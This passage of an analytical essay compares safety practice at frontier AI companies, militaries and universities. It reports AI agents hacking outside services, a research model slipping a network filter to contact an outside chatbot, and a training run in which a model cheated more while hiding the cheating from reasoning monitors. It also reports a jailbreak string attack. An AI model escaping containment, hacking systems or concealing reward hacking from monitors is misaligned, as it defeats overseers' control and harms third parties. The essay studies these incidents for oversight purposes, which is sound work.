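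Courts have less power to force disclosure from militaries than from firms or universities. In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy in 2000. It described a poorly maintained aircraft that lacked the heat shields the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires, and it revealed little about the secret equipment. A company facing the same lawsuit could not have claimed that releasing the report would endanger national security.

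Public records laws, which were used to expose Texas A&M, do not cover firms. People can ask a regulator for a company's reports, but the regulator can withhold trade secrets and has nothing to release if the company was not required to report. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn of a hidden accident from an employee, a contractor or a lawsuit. The GE inspector was a contractor who had seen the cracks himself, but the Japanese government gave his name to the company he had accused.

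Public universities seem to be the most exposed of the three types, because inspectors, courts, journalists and people who file records requests can all get information from them. Private universities avoid most records requests, although federal inspectors can still visit them. Records laws are useful only if somebody files requests and reads the results. The Sunshine Project closed in February 2008, the same month that Texas A&M agreed to pay its fine.

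## How frontier AI companies have behaved

Frontier AI companies face fewer inspectors than a nuclear plant or a laboratory that handles anthrax, so outsiders learn about them largely from what they choose to publish. Two groups have graded those publications. The events of 2026 are better evidence of how the companies behave, because several had to decide what to do when safety became expensive or embarrassing.

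### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The experts graded each company against absolute standards rather than ranking them, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators.

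| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Plans for controlling AI as capable as people or more so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
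| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The wide spread suggests that being a commercial firm does not determine how a developer treats safety. Nationality does not determine it either, since the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French.

Part of the spread reflects how willing companies were to disclose information. Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and the four that did not took the bottom four places. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also has a stake in the debate. It organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement.

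A narrower study scored only safety frameworks, in which companies publish which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

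Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture, which covers everyday habits such as training and drills. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 percent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. A score of 10 percent means that a company's framework barely mentions risk culture, not that its staff are careless.

High scores can also mislead. xAI earned 50 percent for risk culture and 75 percent for protecting employees who speak up. But Stelling and colleagues point out that the company released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, despite having committed to sharing test results. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models, possibly because such companies face less pressure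 to do what they promise.

Frameworks still show outsiders what a company has promised, whether it has weakened the promise and who has the final decision, but not whether staff keep the promise when it delays a product. A company could also faithfully follow a framework that is too weak, just as the CIA's hacking center met all of its agency's security requirements on the day an employee stole its tools.

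### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The incident involved compromised accounts on four services. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its *Preparedness Framework*. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

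OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company then paused some of its training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, stopped for two weeks on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

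The new monitoring was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That is a substantial amount for a company short of computing power, so the pause was a serious measure. But OpenAI accepted this overhead only after its agent had broken into somebody else's systems.

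Critics doubted the method and scale of the response. Part of the monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, that found such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designed its training to reduce that risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. OpenAI had also delayed Astra's release, but members of the public were using the model by October.

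The new arrangements failed in the first known serious incident. On September 20, a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand only two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, they should have paused it about two hours sooner.

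OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and decided not to resume training the model involved. It also published the timings, which showed that it had missed its own target. Few of the organizations in earlier cases were so open so soon. Its record on other incidents is worse. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

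Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that by late October OpenAI had decided to cut off internet access during frontier training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further controls. The company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

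The 35-second limit would not by itself have prevented September's delay, most of which passed before anyone stopped the run. A more relevant change is that the system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. But an automatic stop failed in September, so the value of this change depends on how often OpenAI tests it.

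### Google's training error

In October 2026, Google disclosed a mistake that had harmed nobody. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Such a penalty is meant to discourage cheating, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Applying it to the reasoning also discouraged the model from mentioning that it was cheating.

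According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the model's answers rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs of cheating are a fair measure, the number of unmentioned cases roughly quadrupled. Monitoring only the model's reasoning would have made the model look more honest while it was becoming less honest. Injury targets can mislead managers in the same way if they discourage workers from reporting accidents.

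Nuclear safety experts would count this openness as a good sign, and it gave other developers a specific reason not to make the same mistake. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the admission did Google little harm. Google can also disclose only the problems it knows how to measure. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what its reasoning revealed, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

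### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued.

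This argument has some force, since a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in the lead. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause first. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The companies later called for a slowdown, but only if their competitors, including those in China, stop at the same time.

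The change was probably smaller than it looked. Anthropic's previous framework already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor built equally dangerous models without them. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining the change, which other companies had not always done when they weakened their frameworks. Anthropic has still held back products. In 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in most major software, and released a successor to the public only after adding safeguards. Delaying a release is easier for a company than pausing development, because its researchers can keep working on the next model.

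After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. The claim about safeguards is hard to accept in full, because Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

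In November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing the February change and accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object for the same reasons. The headline also indicates that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and earlier research found more injuries at listed firms that were straining to meet profit forecasts.

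Researchers at the startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

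The intrusion is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its most dangerous assets, since a company may guard its model weights much more closely than its payroll. It also does not show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, because nobody has published results of the same test on them.

### Employees who speak up

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, as Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, apologized and released most former staff from the promise. Anthropic acknowledged the same year that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and told those who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

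Anthropic's framework later promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90 percent for this, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI, whose framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the company has enforced an agreement that forbids criticism.

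Several people left frontier AI companies in 2026 and openly criticized them. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

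Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because the person who compiles a company's safety reports sees what they include and leave out. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Their public statements also suggest that former employees can now speak more freely than in 2024. Some current employees speak openly too, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

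Dismissals are harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said the reason was sex discrimination, which the executive denied, and that the firing was unrelated to any concerns the executive had raised. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute without the personnel records.

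### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed rules on reporting AI incidents, but the rules differ in how much they protect employees.

| | Reporting incidents | Protecting employees |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force since January 2026) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Bans retaliation against staff who work on the gravest risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel |
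| New York (RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027) | Within 72 hours | Relies on the state's general whistleblower law |
| European Union (AI Act) | Without undue delay for serious incidents | Extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to breaches of the act since August 2026 |

California's rules leave out many near misses. They generally count a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it injures or kills someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury or death, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably conclude that it need not report a model that gets onto the internet without permission and prompts a chatbot for help. American rules on dangerous pathogens have a similar gap for spills inside a safety cabinet.

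California's special employee protections cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on ordinary employment law.

Many of the dangers also arise before a model is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers released models. It also covers models used only inside the company in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

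California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, the law may also discourage companies from making specific promises.

### Auditors and an antitrust suit

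On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

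How much the audits reveal will depend on the auditors' access and independence. Some researchers want audits to go much further than the companies have accepted. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt that the audits will reveal much. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic had promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether they worked. Inspectors at the Army's Dugway laboratory, who also checked paperwork, missed the live anthrax there.

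The US government has shown that it can stop a release. In June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the safeguarded successor to Mythos, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Such an order gives companies a stronger reason to be careful than a voluntary audit does. But the government acted after the release, and it used export-control powers rather than a regular system of safety inspection.

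Competition law may make it harder for companies to slow down together. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

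Sharing a warning about a dangerous training method is much easier to defend in court than agreeing to delay products. The suit may therefore do little to stop companies from sharing safety lessons, though cautious company lawyers could still discourage it. American power companies cooperated more easily through INPO because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for the same customers.

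### Practices from older industries

Safer organizations in older fields had several practices that outsiders can look for at AI companies.

| Practice | Where it worked | At frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who sees danger can stop work | Flight decks of US aircraft carriers | OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause suspicious runs, but they were slow to do so in September |
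| A technical authority can overrule production | US naval reactors | Anthropic has an officer who approves training and release, while OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice |
| Staff report small faults to people who can compare them | US naval reactors | OpenAI and Google publish some incidents, but there is no common register of near misses |
| A regulator can close an unsafe site | American commercial reactors | No regular inspections, though the government has suspended a model |
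| Protective habits are the same for everyone | Company chemistry laboratories | OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool-using training of its most capable models only in August 2026 |

The leading AI companies have adopted parts of most of these practices, usually after an incident or under outside pressure. The biggest difference is in who can block a decision. The US Navy's reactor office can reject a ship that Navy commanders want. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, but those leaders are responsible for both safety and the company's competitive position. The Future of Life Institute could not identify a body at Google DeepMind that could halt a release independently of executives.

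Some practices may not transfer well to AI. Naval engineers work with reactors whose behavior they understand in detail, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable. But the company calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

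Drills don't require that kind of understanding. Naval examiners from outside the ship test reactor crews with simulated emergencies. An outside auditor could do much the same at an AI company by triggering an unannounced false alarm during a training run and publishing how long the staff took to stop the run.

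## How militaries and universities have handled AI

As far as outsiders know, no military or university has trained a frontier AI model. The evidence about them concerns smaller systems, such as drones that pick their own targets and models trained on DNA, and how soldiers and academics use models that companies built. This evidence shows how each type of institution reviews risky AI work, but only indirectly how it would manage a training run like OpenAI's.

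### American rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. American policy prohibits neither kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

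| Stage | Who decides or acts | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The service or agency developing the weapon, with advice from a working group if it asks | Whether the weapon is autonomous and whether an exemption applies |
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design allows human judgment, limits attacks to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to bystanders, and there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review |
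| Testing | The service, with the Pentagon's independent testing office for programs it oversees | The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and engineers have looked for unexpected behavior |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Operators understand the weapon, engineers can reprogram it quickly, monitoring is in place and the legal review is complete |
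| After fielding | The service, with the testing office | Changes to the software or surroundings have not damaged safety features |

A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship is exempt from the two senior reviews if a sailor can stop it. A drone that searches an area and decides by itself which trucks to attack needs both reviews, and would need them again if its makers substantially changed its algorithm or set of targets.

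These rules are demanding on paper. Three officials from different offices have to agree, twice, so a program manager cannot approve a weapon alone. But all three work for the same department, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it.

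The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and any system that isn't a weapon. It probably wouldn't cover a language model that summarizes intelligence for officers choosing targets, although the model's mistakes could affect many attacks.

It is hard to tell how well the reviews work because there is little public evidence that anyone has used them. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, that no weapon had been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was still unclear whether any had. The military may have built nothing that required a review, or developers may have designed or classified their weapons to qualify for an exemption. In the second case, the first row of the table would be the most important and the least visible.

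### What auditors found

Auditors have mostly examined the Pentagon's management of AI rather than the safety of particular weapons. In a 2024 evaluation, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department's central AI office still had to act to ensure effective governance. Its recommendations included publishing basic documents with key AI terms. The inspector general announced a follow-up in June 2026 but has not published its findings.

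Another of the inspector general's audits examined Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 military systems. It found that the same AI office had failed to put several required controls on Advana's connections to those systems, according to MeriTalk. FEDweek reports that the GAO, Congress's auditor, found the department had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce. An organization that doesn't know who its AI specialists are will struggle to assign enough of them to safety reviews.

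None of these findings involves an accident, and most large organizations have similar gaps. Still, they are evidence that military discipline doesn't automatically lead an organization to manage a new technology in an orderly way. The findings exist because the Pentagon has an inspector general and Congress has auditors, both of whom publish at least some of their work, while no AI company has an equivalent.

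### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed or had passed poor tests. The office reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, and judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves test plans for the programs it oversees.

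In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work not required by law. Two Democratic members of Congress cite the GAO's figures for what followed in a critical letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

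The office also lost its contractor support, and with it access to test data for about two months. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that remaining staff had to cover more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff worried that the military services could use this route to avoid some testing.

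The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but unnamed sources quoted by Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, said they were partly a reaction to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile defense program. Some programs also left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case.

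By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Officials had already cleared those reports for the public, so removing them seems unlikely to protect any secrets. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to learn which weapons had problems.

### A new command for drones

The military is meanwhile trying to adopt AI faster. President Trump ordered it to do so in June 2026, and in September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that schedules the command to begin operating on October 1, 2027. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by January 7. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available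 authorities as necessary" if legislation does not pass.

Like the Navy's reactor program, the new command would give a single headquarters influence over equipment, careers and training. But its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and under the memo as reported, nobody would have the reactor office's power to refuse unsafe equipment. Whether the command improves safety will probably depend on who has the authority to order its commander to delay.

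*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee backed rules in June that stress human judgment and responsibility, but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

When a military uses a company's model, the company's terms can act as an additional safety rule. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude supported American operations in Venezuela and the Iran war through a military system called Maven. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

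In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

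Both sides argued on safety grounds. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's reasoning by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, along with the wider government ban, as unlawful retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

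The Pentagon has a reasonable point that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces fight. But it could have bought a different model, which the San Francisco ruling left it free to do. Calling Anthropic a security risk went further, and gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about a model's weaknesses. On aircraft carriers, superiors did not punish sailors who stopped a landing by mistake. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic is outside the chain of command and was setting a permanent limit rather than reporting a sudden danger, but the security-risk label could discourage people from giving warnings, much as punishing those sailors could have.

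A company has even less control once it publishes a model's weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not withdraw copies that had already been downloaded. Outsiders can learn little from this case about how carefully the Chinese military tests such tools, because China publishes nothing comparable to the GAO's audits.

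### What university ethics boards miss

Universities' main check on risky research is the ethics board. In the United States, these boards review research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Under federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-term effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. This makes sense for a psychology experiment, where the board's job is to protect the participants, but in AI most of the danger may come from what others do with the result. A team that trains a model on public DNA sequences has no human subjects, so an ethics board may never review its work.

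A similar gap allowed the Minnesota study of Linux, but a board can also review a study and fail to stop it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on Reddit's Change My View forum, where users post opinions and reward replies that persuade them. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some comments used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

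A faculty ethics commission had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The commission's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead even though the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. According to the forum's moderators, they also switched from general arguments to personalized ones without going back to the commission.

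The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the public in April 2025. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be. In their draft, they reported that AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. But some of that success may have come from the invented life stories, so the experiment was a poor measure of how persuasive honest AI would be. The university warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

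OpenAI had already run a safer test of persuasion using posts from the same forum. Its models wrote replies in a closed environment, and paid testers compared them with human replies. In this one small case, a company was more careful than a university, though the company's method could not show how real users would react.

Since 2020, researchers who want grants from Stanford's AI institute have had to describe their project's risks to society and satisfy a review panel before they receive the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and more than half of the researchers surveyed said the review had influenced their project's design. The requirement does not cover Stanford research funded in other ways.

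### Releasing models trained on biological data

Universities and nonprofit institutes build many of the leading models trained on DNA and proteins. These models can help design medicines, and some might eventually help design a more dangerous virus. In most cases the scientists who built a model, rather than an outside body, decide whether to release it. They have strong reasons to share it, since journals expect others to be able to check the work and a widely used model earns citations.

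Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025 with partners at Stanford, Berkeley and Nvidia, is one of the more careful examples. Its developers trained it on more than nine trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. They then published the weights, the code and the training data. This safeguard is weak because anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing data. Other researchers later did so with viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability.

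Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 375 biological AI models and found in early 2025 that about 3 percent had any safeguards. The figure overstates the danger, because many of these models do narrow jobs that would be of little use to an attacker. It also combines university and company models. In a 2025 assessment of 57 leading tools, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience put 13 in their category of greatest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open.

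More than 90 scientists signed voluntary commitments in 2024, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening may be a better safeguard than anything built into an open model, because an attacker has to turn a design into physical material. But nobody enforces these commitments, whereas the precautions agreed at Asilomar became conditions of NIH funding.

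### Too few chips and too few people

Academics do not have enough computing power to train a frontier model today. In 2024 Princeton bought 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its language-model researchers, a large purchase for a university. That year xAI built a cluster of 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, training GPT-4 on Princeton's 300 chips would take more than five years.

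Access to a national supercomputer narrows the gap in computing power between universities and leading companies. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training it took about 6 × 10^24 calculations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is roughly a third of the total for GPT-4, which was released two and a half years earlier. Unlike the leading companies, the developers of Apertus published their data and methods in enough detail for outsiders to study how training shaped the model.

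AI researchers have moved to companies along with the computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI professors a year as in 2006. Universities have lost these researchers, but some of them now run safety teams, so the move has not necessarily hurt safety. But it leaves fewer experts who can criticize a company without risking their jobs.

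Researchers who stay at universities often depend on the companies they study for model access or funding. A company can close the account of a researcher who probes its model for dangerous behavior, and in 2024 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking for protection against this. Companies also fund much academic AI research, which may discourage criticism even if no sponsor asks for silence.

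Universities can still find serious faults without a frontier model of their own. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University developed strings of odd-looking text that made small open models answer harmful requests, and found that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial models. The team warned the companies before publishing. But this method works only as long as open models are similar enough to closed ones. Academics also depend on companies to tell them things such as whether an unreleased model cheats during training.

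### Old habits in a new field

The military has carried its formal safety procedures over to AI better than its practical strengths. Directive 3000.09 has the layered approvals and repeated tests that worked for naval reactors. But the Navy also had stable technology and a technical office whose experts stayed for years. AI software changes constantly, and the Pentagon has cut its testing office's expert staff by more than it has cut the office's workload. The removal of the test reports fits Sagan's account of organizations that protect their own programs, and the unfinished recommendations fit Konisky and Teodoro's finding that governments are hard to regulate.

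Universities have almost the same problem of authority with AI as they had before. Zurich's commission could advise a researcher and Texas Tech's inspectors could report one, but neither could stop the work. Academic openness has changed more. It helped Linux developers and Reddit users learn what researchers had done to them, and it makes Apertus easier to study than any company's best model. A university can always be open about an accident and still be cautious about releasing a dangerous product, but academic culture tends to treat both disclosure and release as publication.

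The small scale of academic work protected the public from accidents in university chemistry labs and reactors. It offers less protection in AI, because a university can train a small biological model that then spreads to thousands of users.

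## Arguments over who should build frontier AI

Companies build frontier AI today, but some critics want a government or an international laboratory to take over. Four arrangements dominate the debate, and the case for each rests partly on an assumption, not always stated by its supporters, about how a certain kind of institution treats danger.

| Arrangement | Who would do the work | Premise about safety |
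|---|---|---|
| National project | Companies under government contract | States guard secrets well and don't have to please investors |
| One merged Western project | A single organization close to the US government | Developers take more care when they have no rivals |
| International laboratory | Its own scientists, or companies under contract | Scientists correct one another, and member countries restrain one another |
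| Competing companies under outside checks | The present companies | Companies fear losses, so courts, auditors and regulators can make carelessness expensive |

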